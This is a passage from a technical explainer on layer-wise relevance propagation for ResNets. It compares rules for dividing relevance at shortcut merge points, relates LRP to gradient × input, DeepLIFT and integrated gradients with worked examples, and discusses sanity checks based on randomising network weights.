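Rᵤ = u/(u + v) · R and Rᵥ = v/(u + v) · R.

At h₁ the shortcut gets a relevance of 2/1 × 1 = 2 and the main branch gets −1. At h₂ the shortcut gets 1 and the main branch gets 2. In total, the shortcut gets 3 and the main branch gets 1, which are the amounts they contributed to the output.

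An advantage of this split is that the addition needs no special treatment. The second element of the merge point, h₂ = ReLU(x₂ + a), is an ordinary neuron with inputs x₂ and a, and LRP-0 divides its relevance in exactly this way. Under this split, a share can be negative or larger than the relevance being divided, as at h₁, and the shares become very large when u and v nearly cancel.

Bassi and colleagues describe the signed split, with a stabilising ε in the denominator, as the standard LRP procedure for shortcuts. Samek and colleagues also use the signed split in effect, although they never write a rule for the addition. To run LRP on ResNet-50, they attach hooks (functions that change a layer's backward pass but not its output) to the linear and convolutional layers and leave the rest to automatic differentiation. The backward pass then carries c, the relevance per unit of activation.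 The addition copies c to both operands, as it would a gradient, which produces the signed split.

The z⁺ rule also has a version for merge points, in which only positive operands get relevance:

Rᵤ = u⁺/(u⁺ + v⁺) · R and Rᵥ = v⁺/(u⁺ + v⁺) · R.

Bassi and colleagues use this version for maps that should contain only positive evidence. At h₁ it assigns all of the relevance, 1, to the shortcut. At h₂ it gives the same result as the signed split because both operands are positive.

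The z⁺ rule can be defined as dropping negative weights or as dropping negative contributions, and the difference matters here. The two definitions agree when every input is zero or positive, which holds for most layers because a ReLU comes before them. But the main branch of a residual block reaches the addition before any ReLU, so v can be negative. Both weights of the addition are 1, so a program that drops only negative weights drops nothing and returns the signed split. For any layer with negative inputs, Bassi and colleagues pass the positive inputs through the positive weights and the negative inputs through the negative weights, then add the results. This roughly doubles the computation for the layer.

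LRP-αβ, another rule from the original LRP paper, works badly at an addition because it can change the total relevance. It distributes α times the relevance over the positive contributions and β times the relevance over the negative ones, with α + β = 1. *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* reports that Bach and colleagues used α = 2 and β = −1. A neuron with hundreds of inputs nearly always has contributions of both signs, so the two parts add up to the original relevance. An addition has only two inputs. At h₂ both are positive, so only the α part is distributed, and the relevance of 3 becomes 6.

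### Equal shares

The symmetric split ignores the values of the operands:

Rᵤ = Rᵥ = R/2.

Splitting relevance equally between the shortcut and the main branch is simple and stable. *A Novel Multimodal RUL Framework for Remaining Useful Life Estimation* does this for its residual addition, dividing the relevance by the number of inputs. The paper calls this an application of LRP-0, but LRP-0 gives equal shares only when the inputs are equal.

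In the two-pixel network, the symmetric split gives each path 0.5 at h₁ and 1.5 at h₂, so the main branch gets positive relevance at h₁ even though it reduced that element. An operand can also get relevance when its value is zero, so a main branch that had learned to output zero would still receive half the relevance at its merge point.

Over a whole network, this split fixes in advance how much relevance each path carries. If the layers inside the branches conserve relevance, each addition halves the total on a path, so each of ResNet-50's 65,536 paths carries 1/65,536 of the output. The average path goes through 8 of the 16 main branches, and neither the image nor the training can change that average. Evidence from He and colleagues that the blocks of a deep ResNet modify their input only slightly suggests that the real contributions are less even.

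### Shares by absolute value

Otsuki and colleagues object that the symmetric split takes no account of how much each operand contributes. Their method uses what they call ratio-based splitting, which divides relevance in proportion to absolute values:

Rᵤ = |u|/(|u| + |v|) · R and Rᵥ = |v|/(|u| + |v|) · R.

They justify it by the main branch's role in a block with an identity shortcut. There, v is the change the block makes to its input, so a larger |v| means the block's parameters had more effect on that element.

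Both fractions are always between 0 and 1, so neither share can exceed the relevance being divided. When u and v have the same sign, the result matches the signed split. When the signs differ, the operand that lowered the sum still gets positive relevance. At h₁ the shortcut gets 2/3 and the main branch gets 1/3, even though the main branch lowered h₁ from 2 to 1. Bach and colleagues' linear example showed the same loss of sign.

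The structure of the ResNet limits this error. An identity shortcut carries the output of an earlier ReLU, so u is never negative. If v is negative and larger in magnitude than u, the ReLU after the addition outputs zero, and an element with the value zero gets no relevance from later layers under Otsuki and colleagues' rules. So whenever operands of opposite sign receive relevance, u has the larger magnitude and the main branch gets less than half. A projection shortcut can be negative, and then it may get the undeserved credit instead.

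### No relevance for identity shortcuts

Otsuki and colleagues also consider a rule that treats the two kinds of shortcut differently. A projection shortcut multiplies its input by learned weights, which can emphasise some elements over others. An identity shortcut transforms nothing. One could therefore set

Rᵤ = 0 and Rᵥ = R

at the 12 identity shortcuts of ResNet-50 and divide relevance only at the 4 projections.

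The argument is wrong because a branch can contribute to the output without changing the signal. In the two-pixel network, the identity shortcut leaves its input unchanged but supplies 3 of the 4 units of output. If the hidden neuron depended only on the second pixel, this rule would give the first pixel a score of zero, even though that pixel directly contributes 2 units to the output.

The rule also affects where relevance ends up in the image. An identity shortcut returns relevance to the position it came from, while the 3×3 convolution in the main branch spreads it over neighbouring positions. Without the identity shortcuts, all the relevance passes through that convolution in block after block. Otsuki and colleagues rejected the rule after preliminary experiments, and their final method divides relevance by absolute value at every shortcut.

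### Rescaled branches in Relative LRP

*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* starts from a different complaint, that LRP-0 divides by totals that may be close to zero. The method leaves out this division. If neuron j has Mⱼ inputs, the contribution that input i gets through it is

xᵢwᵢⱼRⱼ / Mⱼ.

The contributions in this formula need not sum to Rⱼ, so each layer multiplies the total by some factor. In a sequential network, this doesn't affect the ranking of the pixels, because every pixel's score includes the same factors. But in a residual block, the two paths have different factors, so the method rescales the relevance from each path before adding them.

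Let Aᵢ be the contribution that the shortcut returns to element i of the block's input, and Bᵢ the contribution that the main branch returns. The combined score is

Rᵢ = Aᵢ · (A_end / A_start) + Bᵢ · (B_end / B_start),

where A_end and B_end are the sums of the contributions at the end of the block and A_start and B_start are the sums that reach its beginning. After rescaling, each path has the same total at both ends.

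In the two-pixel network, this step can change which pixel ranks first. The contributions at h are in the ratio 1 to 3, so we take them as (1, 3). According to the paper, an identity shortcut has the same contributions at its input as at its output, so the shortcut starts with the full (1, 3). If the main branch does too, the hidden neuron gets −0.5 × 2 × 1 + 1 × 2 × 3 = 5 and passes 5 × 2/2 = 5 and 5 × 1/2 = 2.5 to the pixels. Adding these to the shortcut's contributions gives (6, 5.5), with the first pixel ahead. If we first rescale the main branch's contributions to sum to 4 instead of 7.5, they become (8/3, 4/3), and the combined map is (11/3, 13/3), with the second pixel ahead.

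That map sums to 8, twice the output, which is consistent with the method's aim of conserving relevance only up to a factor. Halving it gives (11/6, 13/6), the same map as the symmetric split, because rescaling gives both branches the same total regardless of what they contributed.

The rescaling also brings back the division that the method was meant to avoid, as stated in the paper's abstract for skip connections. If a main branch returned contributions of 3 and −2.9, which sum to 0.1, rescaling them to sum to 4 would multiply both by 40.

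### The same network under each rule

To compare complete maps, we have to propagate the main branch's relevance from its output m back to the pixels. The hidden neuron a is the only input to both elements of m, so it gets all their relevance. Taken literally, the z⁺ formula is undefined at the first element, because the only weight there is −0.5, which makes the denominator zero. This is less likely in real convolutions, which have many inputs. LRP then divides the hidden neuron's relevance between the pixels. The first row of the table includes the bias in the denominator, as LRP-0 does, and the other rows leave it out.

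| Rule at the merge point | Shortcut | Main branch | First pixel | Second pixel | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 3 | 1 | 3 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| Signed, bias left out | 3 | 1 | 8/3 | 4/3 | none |
| Positive operands only | 2 | 2 | 7/3 | 5/3 | none |
| Absolute values | 5/3 | 7/3 | 20/9 | 16/9 | none |
| Symmetric | 2 | 2 | 11/6 | 13/6 | none |
| Nothing to identity shortcuts | 0 | 4 | 8/3 | 4/3 | none |

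Under the absolute-value split, the first pixel receives 2/3 through the shortcut and the second receives 1. The hidden neuron receives 1/3 + 2 = 7/3 and passes two thirds of that, 14/9, to the first pixel and one third, 7/9, to the second. The first pixel's score is 2/3 + 14/9 = 20/9, and the second's is 1 + 7/9 = 16/9.

Every row sums to 4 once the bias is counted, but the first pixel's score ranges from 11/6 to 3. The symmetric split gives the second pixel the higher score, while every other row gives the first pixel the higher score. This happens because h₂ has most of the relevance, and the second pixel's shortcut gets 1.5 there although it contributed only 1 of the 3. At h₁, the first pixel's shortcut contributed 2 but gets only 0.5.

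The totals for each path don't determine the map either. Counting only positive operands and dividing equally both assign each path a relevance of 2, but they rank the pixels in opposite orders.

Conversely, two rules can produce the same map while attributing different amounts of the output to the shortcut. The signed split without the bias attributes 3 of the output to the shortcut, and the last rule attributes none. Both maps are (8/3, 4/3), which is also the integrated gradients map for a black baseline. The maps match because the shortcut and the hidden neuron both divide credit between these two pixels in the ratio 2 to 1, so the amount that goes through each doesn't affect the result. In a larger network, the main branch and the shortcut would usually give more credit to different pixels.

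### What a test of conservation can detect

Conservation is central to Otsuki and colleagues' case for their method. They argue that an explanation is valid only if the contributions of all inputs sum to the model's output, and they tested whether their method meets this condition on 100 ImageNet images. For each image, they summed the relevance at the inputs of the last and first residual blocks of ResNet-50 and at the image itself. They plotted each sum against the probability that the network gave the class, which is the value their propagation starts from. All the points fell on the line where the two are equal.

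This is good evidence that their program loses no relevance. A mistake at a fork, such as averaging the two returning amounts, would have moved the points off the line. But the test can't support splitting relevance in proportion to absolute values over other ways of splitting it. The two fractions in their formula sum to 1 by construction, as do those in the symmetric split and in the rule that gives identity shortcuts nothing. With the same rules in the other layers, any of the three would have produced the same plot, and so would a random split of each element's relevance, provided the two shares added up to the whole.

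The test also depends on leaving the biases out of the denominators. With biases included, even a correct program could produce pixel scores that miss the line, like those in the first row of the table.

Choosing between the rules therefore requires some other reason. The signed split follows from the rule for ordinary neurons, so consistency is a reason to prefer it. The case for the absolute-value split rests on stability and on experiments in which Otsuki and colleagues compared it with the alternatives.

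### Projection shortcuts

Otsuki and colleagues say that the original LRP applies to identity shortcuts but can't be applied directly to shortcuts that change the size of the signal (projection shortcuts). This is difficult to reconcile with Bassi and colleagues, whose standard procedure covers both kinds. After the division at the merge point, a projection shortcut's relevance goes back through its convolution by the same rule as in any other convolution, then joins the main branch's relevance at the fork. Bassi and colleagues implemented this for ResNets of 18, 34, 50, 101 and 152 layers. The hook-based version of LRP that Samek and colleagues ran on ResNet-50 in 2020 also had to pass relevance through that network's four projection shortcuts.

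The LRP formula applies to a projection shortcut because its 1×1 convolution is a linear layer. Suppose one of the convolution's outputs is u = 0.5x₁ + x₂, which equals 2 at x = (2, 1), and the merge point gives it relevance 2. Each input contributes 1, so LRP-0 gives each a relevance of 1. Otsuki and colleagues' method handles the projection in much the same way, using the z⁺ rule. Their method is better described as a new way of dividing relevance at the addition than as the first way of propagating it through a projection.

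### Grid artifacts from strided shortcuts

Projection shortcuts do cause a visible problem when they reduce the resolution. In ResNet-50, the shortcuts that open the second, third and fourth stages use a 1×1 convolution with a stride of 2 in each direction. Because the convolution covers only one position at a time, it uses just a quarter of the positions. On the way back, relevance from the shortcut can reach only those positions, so it forms a regular grid of isolated points with zeros between them.

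The main branch doesn't have the same gaps if its stride is on the 3×3 convolution, as in PyTorch's ResNet-50, because neighbouring windows overlap. A single row of positions shows how the two patterns combine. If every element at the merge point has relevance 1 and splits it equally between the branches, the shortcut returns 1/2 to each even position and nothing to the odd ones. If the three inputs to each window of the main branch contribute equally, each gets 1/6 from that window. Even positions lie in one window and odd positions in two, so the main branch gives them 1/6 and 1/3. The totals are 2/3 for even positions and 1/3 for odd ones.

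The strength of the grid depends on the shortcut's share of the relevance. If the shortcut receives a quarter instead of half, it returns 1/4 to the even positions, and the main branch returns 1/4 to the even positions and 1/2 to the odd ones. Every position then has 1/2, and the grid disappears. The grid is partly real, since the even positions do have an extra route to the output. It becomes an artifact when the rule at the merge point gives the shortcut more relevance than its contribution justifies, as the symmetric split may do.

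The spacing grows with each strided shortcut that relevance passes through. Relevance that takes only shortcuts from the last stage back to the first passes through three strided ones and reaches one in 64 positions in the first stage's feature map. These positions are 8 apart in the feature map, or 32 pixels apart in the image. The max pooling and the initial convolution then spread the relevance at each position over a small patch of pixels.

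*Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* traces artifacts in maps by Jung, Han and Choi mostly to the shortcut's upsampling. Rescaling keeps the shortcut's grid from overwhelming the main branch when their magnitudes are very different. But it multiplies all of the shortcut's contributions by the same number, so the zeros between the grid points remain. Samek and colleagues suggest that strided convolutions are also why LRP performed worse on ResNet-50 than on VGG-16, which reduces its resolution by pooling. Every position in VGG-16 belongs to a pooling window, so none is left out just because of where it lies on a grid.

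## When do LRP and gradient × input give the same map, and what changes when they differ?

For the two-pixel network at (2, 1), LRP-0 with the bias in its denominator gives the map (3, 1.5), the same as gradient × input. The two methods agree on every network whose only nonlinearity is the ReLU, with or without shortcuts. Other LRP rules usually give smoother maps, but some make the map nearly independent of the network's later layers.

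### A proof by induction

The claim is that LRP-0 gives every neuron i the relevance

Rᵢ = aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the neuron's activation. For a pixel, aᵢ is the pixel value, so the right side is gradient × input.

The proof works backward from the output. There the relevance is f, and the derivative of f with respect to itself is 1, so the claim holds. Now take a neuron i and suppose the claim holds for every neuron j that it feeds. Neuron j computes zⱼ = Σₖ aₖwₖⱼ + bⱼ and then aⱼ = ReLU(zⱼ). LRP-0 sends neuron i the message

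(aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ = (aᵢwᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · aⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ.

If zⱼ is positive, aⱼ equals zⱼ and the two cancel, so the message is aᵢ · wᵢⱼ · ∂f/∂aⱼ. If zⱼ is negative, aⱼ is zero and so is the message. In both cases the message is aᵢ times the term that neuron j adds to ∂f/∂aᵢ under the chain rule. The messages from all the neurons j therefore add up to aᵢ · ∂f/∂aᵢ.

A merge point is a special case of this step. If the shortcut brings u, the main branch brings v and g is the gradient at their sum, the sum has relevance (u + v)·g. The shortcut's share is then

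u/(u + v) · (u + v)·g = u·g.

The main branch gets v·g in the same way. The cancellation also works when v is negative, as long as the sum isn't zero. Both methods add what the branches send back to the fork, so the claim also holds for the block's input. The induction still works with shortcuts, because in a network without loops we can always process a neuron after all the neurons it feeds.

Ancona and colleagues reach the same result from a more general one. They show that LRP-0 multiplies the input by a modified gradient, in which the ratio of output to input, f(z)/z, replaces the slope of each nonlinearity f. For a ReLU this ratio is 1 when z is positive and 0 when it is negative, exactly like the slope. They state the result for LRP-ε, but it is exact only when ε is zero. (Their printed formula also places the bias inside the sum over inputs, which would count it once for each input.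 The proof needs it to count once.)

The equality also shows up in measurements. *Hidden Conflicts in Neural Networks and Their Implications for Explainability* (Dejl, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested attribution methods on ReLU networks for seven tabular datasets. It compared them by infidelity, which measures how badly the scores predict the change in output when the inputs change. LRP and gradient × input had identical infidelity on six datasets, including COMPAS (12.85) and HELOC (14.52). On the seventh, Covertype, they differed by 1–2%.

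For residual networks, the equality means LRP-0 has the same weaknesses as gradient × input. The sum of its pixel scores differs from the output by the same bias terms, and its maps are just as noisy. Any advantage LRP has over gradient × input on a ReLU network must come from how its other rules differ from LRP-0.

### Can the shared denominator vanish?

Ngorima, Helberg and Davel (2026), in *REACH*, argue that gradient × input suits residual networks better than LRP-ε. The network they study has five residual blocks and estimates how a radio channel between moving vehicles distorts a signal. Where the two paths of a block merge, LRP-ε divides by their sum plus ε. That sum can be close to zero because the paths cancel or because a weak signal leaves both of them small, and the scores would then depend more on ε than on the network. Gradient × input avoids this problem because the chain rule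 doesn't divide by the sum.

For example, suppose the shortcut contributes 1, the main branch contributes −0.999 and the gradient at their sum is c. The sum is 0.001, so the relevance to divide between the shortcut and the main branch is 0.001c.

| Method | Shortcut | Main branch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | c | −0.999c | 0.001c |
| LRP-0 | c | −0.999c | 0.001c |
| LRP-ε with ε = 0.01 | 0.0909c | −0.0908c | 0.00009c |

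LRP-0 divides by 0.001 here, but the relevance contains the same factor, so the shortcut gets exactly c. The divisor also cancels when both paths are weak, so if each contributes 0.001, each gets 0.001c. LRP-0 fails only when the sum is exactly zero, or so close to zero that a program cannot represent the quotient. Programs that pass back relevance per unit of activation, as the hooks of Samek and colleagues do, avoid even this problem because they never divide at the addition.

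The objection is correct about the stabiliser. LRP-ε multiplies the credit passing through a sum z by |z|/(|z| + ε), so in this example it removes ten elevenths of the credit on both paths. If the sum were 1 instead of 0.001, LRP-ε would remove only about 1%. The objection is therefore a reason to choose a small ε or none, not to reject dividing relevance in proportion to signed contributions.

Gradient × input also produces large opposite scores when two contributions nearly cancel. Its scores of c and −0.999c are each about a thousand times as large as the relevance that arrived. Someone who regards such pairs as noise might prefer LRP-ε, because its stabiliser suppresses them.

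Ngorima and colleagues' second reason is that their convolutions use weight normalisation, for which LRP has no rule. Weight normalisation stores each filter as a length and a direction. After training, their product is an ordinary fixed weight, so LRP-0 can use it without a new rule.

### What breaks the equality

The proof requires the activation in a neuron's relevance to cancel with the denominator of the LRP rule. Each of the following changes prevents this cancellation.

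| Change | Why the two no longer cancel |
|---|---|
| A sizeable ε | The denominator is larger than the neuron's value |
| LRP-γ or the z⁺ rule | The denominator is a sum of altered contributions |
| Absolute-value or symmetric splits | The shares at an addition are no longer u·g and v·g |
| Biases left out | The denominator is z − b instead of z |
| An activation other than ReLU | f(z)/z differs from the slope of f |

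In a residual network, the effect of ε accumulates more along some paths than others. In each block of ResNet-50, the main branch passes through three convolutions and an addition, while the shortcut passes through only the addition. Suppose every neuron's value has size 1, ε is 0.01 and the program also applies the stabiliser at additions. A path that takes only shortcuts through the 16 blocks keeps 1/1.01¹⁶ ≈ 85% of its credit, and a path that takes only main branches keeps 1/1.01⁶⁴ ≈ 53%. The stabiliser is meant to prevent numerical errors, but it also shifts credit toward the shortcuts. Real activations vary in size, so the actual shift depends on the image and the network.

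For activations other than ReLU, how well the ratio f(z)/z substitutes for the slope at z depends largely on whether f(0) = 0. The hyperbolic tangent meets this condition, so its ratio is the average slope between 0 and z, which is a reasonable substitute. The sigmoid has f(0) = 0.5, so at z = 0.01 its ratio is about 50, although its slope never exceeds 0.25. Ancona and colleagues found that LRP-ε failed to give meaningful maps with sigmoid and softplus activations. They suspect that these very large ratios caused the scores to concentrate on a few inputs.

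### DeepLIFT between LRP and integrated gradients

DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje proposed in 2017, measures each neuron against its value for a baseline input. It runs the network on the image and on the baseline, then passes credit backward. Its rescale rule replaces the slope of each nonlinearity with the ratio of the two changes,

(f(z) − f(z′)) / (z − z′),

where z is the nonlinearity's input for the image and z′ its input for the baseline. Linear layers use their weights as in an ordinary gradient, and at the pixels the method multiplies by the difference between image and baseline. A bias has the same value in both runs, so it drops out of z − z′.

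DeepLIFT's rule resembles both LRP-0 and integrated gradients (IG). With z′ = 0 and f(0) = 0, its ratio becomes f(z)/z, as in LRP-0. Ancona and colleagues prove that DeepLIFT and LRP-0 agree with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity has f(0) = 0. The ratio is also the average slope of the nonlinearity between z′ and z. IG averages the gradient of the whole network along the line from the baseline to the input, whereas DeepLIFT averages the slope of each nonlinearity separately and then applies the chain rule once. Averages don't generally obey the chain rule, so DeepLIFT only approximates IG, but it needs just one backward pass.

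In the two-pixel network with a black baseline, the input to the hidden ReLU rises from −1 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so DeepLIFT uses a slope of 2/3. IG's average slope along the line is also 2/3. The main branch contributes 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3 to each pixel's multiplier and the shortcut contributes 1, which gives the map (8/3, 4/3). The table compares this image with (1, 3), for which the main branch makes the first element of the sum negative.

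| Method | Map for (2, 1) | Map for (1, 3) |
|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 and gradient × input | (3, 1.5) | (1, 6) |
| DeepLIFT, rescale rule | (8/3, 4/3) | (0.75, 5.25) |
| IG | (8/3, 4/3) | (1.125, 4.875) |

The DeepLIFT and IG scores sum to the output for both images, which is 4 for the first and 6 for the second. The two methods divide the output for (1, 3) differently because of the merge point. At its first element, the ReLU outputs zero for both this image and the baseline, so DeepLIFT assigns no contribution through that element. Along the line from black to the image, however, the element rises to 0.25 before the hidden neuron switches on and brings it back to zero. This rise and fall adds 0.375 to the first pixel's IG score and −0.375 to the second's.

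Dejl and colleagues call such a cancellation a conflict. Their example is the neuron ReLU(0.9x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1). The second input suppresses an output of 0.9, but gradient-based methods give both inputs a score of zero. IG does too, because the neuron is off along the whole integration path. They estimate that 49% of the neurons in the fully connected networks they tested are involved in conflicts that these methods miss. In their experiments, DeepLIFT also closely matched IG, with identical or nearly identical infidelity values on all seven datasets. The values differed most on Covertype, where they were 616.11 and 618.00. Ancona and colleagues likewise found that DeepLIFT approximates IG well in most cases, especially for simple models.

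*Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (Deng, Zou and colleagues, 2023) also groups the two methods together. It splits the output into effects that depend on one input and effects that need several inputs at once. A fair method should assign each single-input effect entirely to its own input, and divide each joint effect fully among only the inputs involved. DeepLIFT's rescale rule and IG both satisfy these principles. The principles don't specify how inputs should share a joint effect, so they give no basis for choosing between the two maps for (1, 3). The analysis relies on Taylor expansions, which require a smooth approximation of the ReLU.

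### Why positive-only rules can lose the later layers

The z⁺ rule departs much further from the gradient. It ignores negative contributions, so relevance never turns negative. This prevents large scores of opposite sign and removes much of the noise in LRP-0 maps. But *When Explanations Lie* (Sixt, Granz and Landgraf, 2020) shows that the rule can also remove information about which class the map is meant to explain.

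They start from the fact that the z⁺ rule multiplies the relevance of each layer by a matrix without negative entries. The backward pass through many layers is a product of such matrices. Under mild conditions, a long product of this kind approaches a matrix of rank one, which has the form C = cγᵀ for two fixed vectors c and γ. Multiplying it by any relevance vector v gives

Cv = c(γᵀv),

and γᵀv is a single number. The starting relevance can therefore change the size or sign of the map but not its pattern. Geometrically, each matrix replaces its inputs with positive mixtures of its columns, and repeated mixing narrows the range of possible directions.

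A network with two neurons per layer is enough to show the effect and how a shortcut changes it. Suppose each neuron passes two thirds of its relevance to the neuron in the same position one layer back and one third to the other neuron in that layer. All the relevance starts on the first neuron. The next table gives the amount in the first position after a number of layers, with and without shortcuts. In the columns with shortcuts, each layer is the main branch of a residual block, and the shortcut gets a fixed share of the relevance at every addition.

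| Layers or blocks | No shortcut | Shortcut gets 50% | Shortcut gets 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.667 | 0.833 | 0.967 |
| 5 | 0.502 | 0.566 | 0.854 |
| 16 | 0.500 | 0.501 | 0.666 |

A value of 0.5 means that the starting position no longer matters. Shortcuts return relevance to where it came from, which slows the convergence but doesn't prevent it. The speed depends on how much relevance the rule at the merge point gives to the shortcut.

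Convolutions also slow this convergence. A 1×1 convolution causes convergence only within one position, while overlapping 3×3 convolutions spread it to neighbouring positions. The feature map in the last stage of ResNet-50 is only 7 × 7, and Sixt and colleagues point out that a few 3×3 convolutions there are enough to mix most of it.

To measure the effect, they replaced the relevance at a late layer with two random vectors, propagated both backward through the unchanged network and computed the cosine similarity of the results at each earlier layer. A similarity of 1 means that both vectors produce the same pattern. They did this for 200 images with five random vectors each, on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small six-layer network. Except for LRP-0 and DeepLIFT, every method with a modified backward rule converged to a median similarity of at least 0.99, although LRP-αβ with α = 5 converged less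 strongly on VGG-16. A similarity of 0.99 still leaves the two vectors about 8 degrees apart. For the z⁺ rule, the median similarity was within a millionth of 1, even on the small network.

On an image with a cat and a dog, the z⁺ maps of VGG-16 for the two classes were almost indistinguishable. Across the test images, Sixt and colleagues compared the map for the correct class with the map for a random class, using the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8. Maps that barely change between classes can still satisfy conservation, because their scores can sum to the output while their pattern stays the same for every class.

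A common remedy is to use LRP-0 for the fully connected layers at the end of a network and LRP-αβ for the convolutions. On VGG-16, this let the later layers change the relative strength of broad regions, but not the detail within them. It did not solve the problem on ResNet-50, which has one fully connected layer. The averaging layer before it sends the same relevance vector to every position of the last feature map, apart from scaling by activation. The convolutions that follow in the backward pass mix the whole map.

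LRP-0 did not converge in this way because it is equivalent to gradient × input, and products of matrices with entries of both signs need not converge. DeepLIFT did not converge for a related reason. The version that Sixt and colleagues tested carries positive and negative relevance in two streams, which keep mixing because positive relevance becomes negative when it passes through a negative weight. When the researchers removed this mixing, each stream became a separate chain, and DeepLIFT converged like the other methods. In ResNet-50's first layers, however, numerical instability made the similarity of this altered version impossible to interpret.

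The theorem doesn't cover LRP-γ with a moderate γ, because that rule still passes on some negative contributions. Whether its map remains sensitive to the later layers depends on γ and the network's weights. Sixt and colleagues accept that insensitivity may do little harm in some applications, such as diagnosing Alzheimer's disease from brain scans, where local features are predictive by themselves and the image contains no competing object.

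### Tests that randomise the network

Sixt and colleagues also used an older test from *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018). It replaces a trained network's weights with random ones and checks whether the map changes. In the cascading version, the replacement starts at the last layer and moves toward the input. A second test in the same paper retrains the network on randomly permuted labels. Adebayo and colleagues proposed these tests because an edge detector, which uses no network, produces images that look like many attribution maps.

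Gradient × input doesn't pass such checks easily, even though it depends on the later layers. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) gives an example where the outline of a bird stays visible at every stage of randomization. In *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019), the gradient × input maps of a digit classifier all show the digit 3 in the image, whichever class they explain. This happens because multiplying any gradient by the pixel values leaves the image visible in the map, not because of rank-one convergence.

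Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks for Evaluations of Deep Neural Network Explanations*, object to ranking attribution methods by randomization tests. Several of them helped develop LRP, so they have a stake in the outcome, but they support their objections with proofs and experiments. They began with the finding that several LRP variants scored worse than gradient-based methods under randomization, but much better when the test was to blur the highest-scoring regions of the image and measure how far the class score fell.

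One of their explanations concerns the measurement. SSIM includes the factor

(2σ_AB + C₂) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C₂),

where σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of two maps within a patch, σ_AB is their covariance and C₂ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance near zero, so their SSIM is close to its minimum. The test counts a low SSIM as success, and a method that returned random numbers would therefore score extremely well. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, as Balduzzi and colleagues found, which gives gradient-based methods an advantage that has nothing to do with faithfulness.

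Another explanation applies directly to shortcuts. Randomising a layer in a main branch leaves the shortcut around it intact. Binder and colleagues randomised a convolution in the last block of ResNet-34 and found that the 1,000 class scores before and after were significantly correlated. They then used LRP to split the map into the part that returned through the shortcut and the part that returned through the main branch. The main branch's part changed strongly, but it was the weaker of the two. The shortcut's part hardly changed, and neither did the total. They model the network locally as

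f(x) ≈ A(x; θ) + B(x),

where θ stands for the randomised weights and B is what the shortcut carries. A faithful map has to keep the part that explains B. In the two-pixel network, for example, the shortcut's credit of (2, 1) survives any change to the main branch that leaves the final ReLUs active.

Networks without shortcuts also keep some structure. Binder and colleagues prove that neurons with large activations tend to dominate the next layer even when that layer's weights are random. Their formula gives a group of neurons about a 3% chance of contributing more than an equally large group whose activations are ten times as large. Bright regions in the last feature map before the randomized layers therefore tend to stay bright in the attribution map.

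The outcome can also depend on the task. In *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Yona and Greenfeld (2021) built images containing two objects and trained separate networks to classify one or the other. The plain gradient gave maps that focused on the relevant object and differed from those of a random network. So did guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at each ReLU and had failed the original test.

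These replies weaken the case against LRP from randomization tests, and they matter most for residual networks, where so much of the signal bypasses the randomised layers. They don't answer the rest of Sixt and colleagues' evidence. The cosine measurement doesn't change the network's weights or use SSIM. The comparison between classes does use SSIM, but noise can only lower that index, so it cannot explain values close to 1. The maps for a cat and a dog are nearly identical, and although the network may well use some of the same image regions for both classes, the resulting overlap would hardly explain so close a match. Binder and colleagues accept randomization as a yes-or-no check on whether a map responds to the weights at all. For networks with shortcuts, they suggest leaving the shortcut's contribution out of the comparison.

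### When the routes change but the map does not

*Playing the network backward* (2026) recasts attribution as a game in which two players trace routes backward through the network, from the output to the pixels. The paper examines what happens along these routes, while an attribution map records only where the weighted routes end.

In the version of the game that yields gradients, a route stops at any inactive neuron. From an active neuron, it moves to an input with probability proportional to the absolute value of the connecting weight, and if that weight is negative, the turn passes to the opponent. Each step also multiplies the route's own weight by the sum of the absolute values of the neuron's input weights, which undoes the division by that sum used to get probabilities. The gradient at a pixel is the total weight of the routes that reach it on the first player's turn minus the total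 weight of those that reach it on the opponent's turn.

At (2, 1), the two-pixel network has three routes from the output to the first pixel. The shortcut has weight 1, and so does the route through h₂ and the hidden neuron. The third route, through h₁ and the hidden neuron, has weight 0.5 and crosses a negative connection, so it belongs to the opponent. Subtracting its weight from the sum of the other two gives 1 + 1 − 0.5 = 1.5, the gradient found earlier.

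A second version yields the LRP-αβ rules. A player chooses the next neuron in proportion to its contribution, which includes the activation as well as the weight. Positive and negative contributions form separate streams, scaled by α and β. The stabiliser ε gives the player an option to leave the network, which is used mainly at neurons whose inputs contribute little. Gradients and LRP-αβ therefore both describe routes through the same network but choose and weight them differently.

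To test sensitivity to the network's weights, the paper compares the probabilities of whole routes, Π_A and Π_B, before and after randomization. It uses the Hellinger distance,

H = √(1 − Σ √(Π_A · Π_B)),

where the sum runs over all routes. The distance is 0 if the two networks have identical route probabilities and 1 if they have no route in common. In both versions of the game, it rose as soon as the last layer was random and then levelled off near the value for completely random networks. Some maps nevertheless kept much of their structure. After full randomization, the LRP-αβ map of a vision transformer still had a rank correlation of 0.454 in absolute value with the original, and the LRP-ε map of VGG-16 had one of 0.341. Images whose maps changed little were no more likely to be those whose routes changed little.

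This fits the rank-one argument. Under the z⁺ rule, routes behave like a random walk whose position depends less and less on where it started, so different routes can lead to nearly the same distribution over pixels. An insensitive map therefore doesn't prove that the backward calculation ignored the later layers.

But the result supports LRP less than it may seem to. Route probabilities are computed from the weights or contributions, so one would expect them to change when the weights do. The Hellinger distance also ignores how much relevance each route carries, so it cannot distinguish between different choices of α and β. Most importantly, someone looking at a heatmap sees only where the routes end. The paper accepts this limit and leaves the failure at the level of the map unresolved.

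## Why does the way a network is written change its LRP map?

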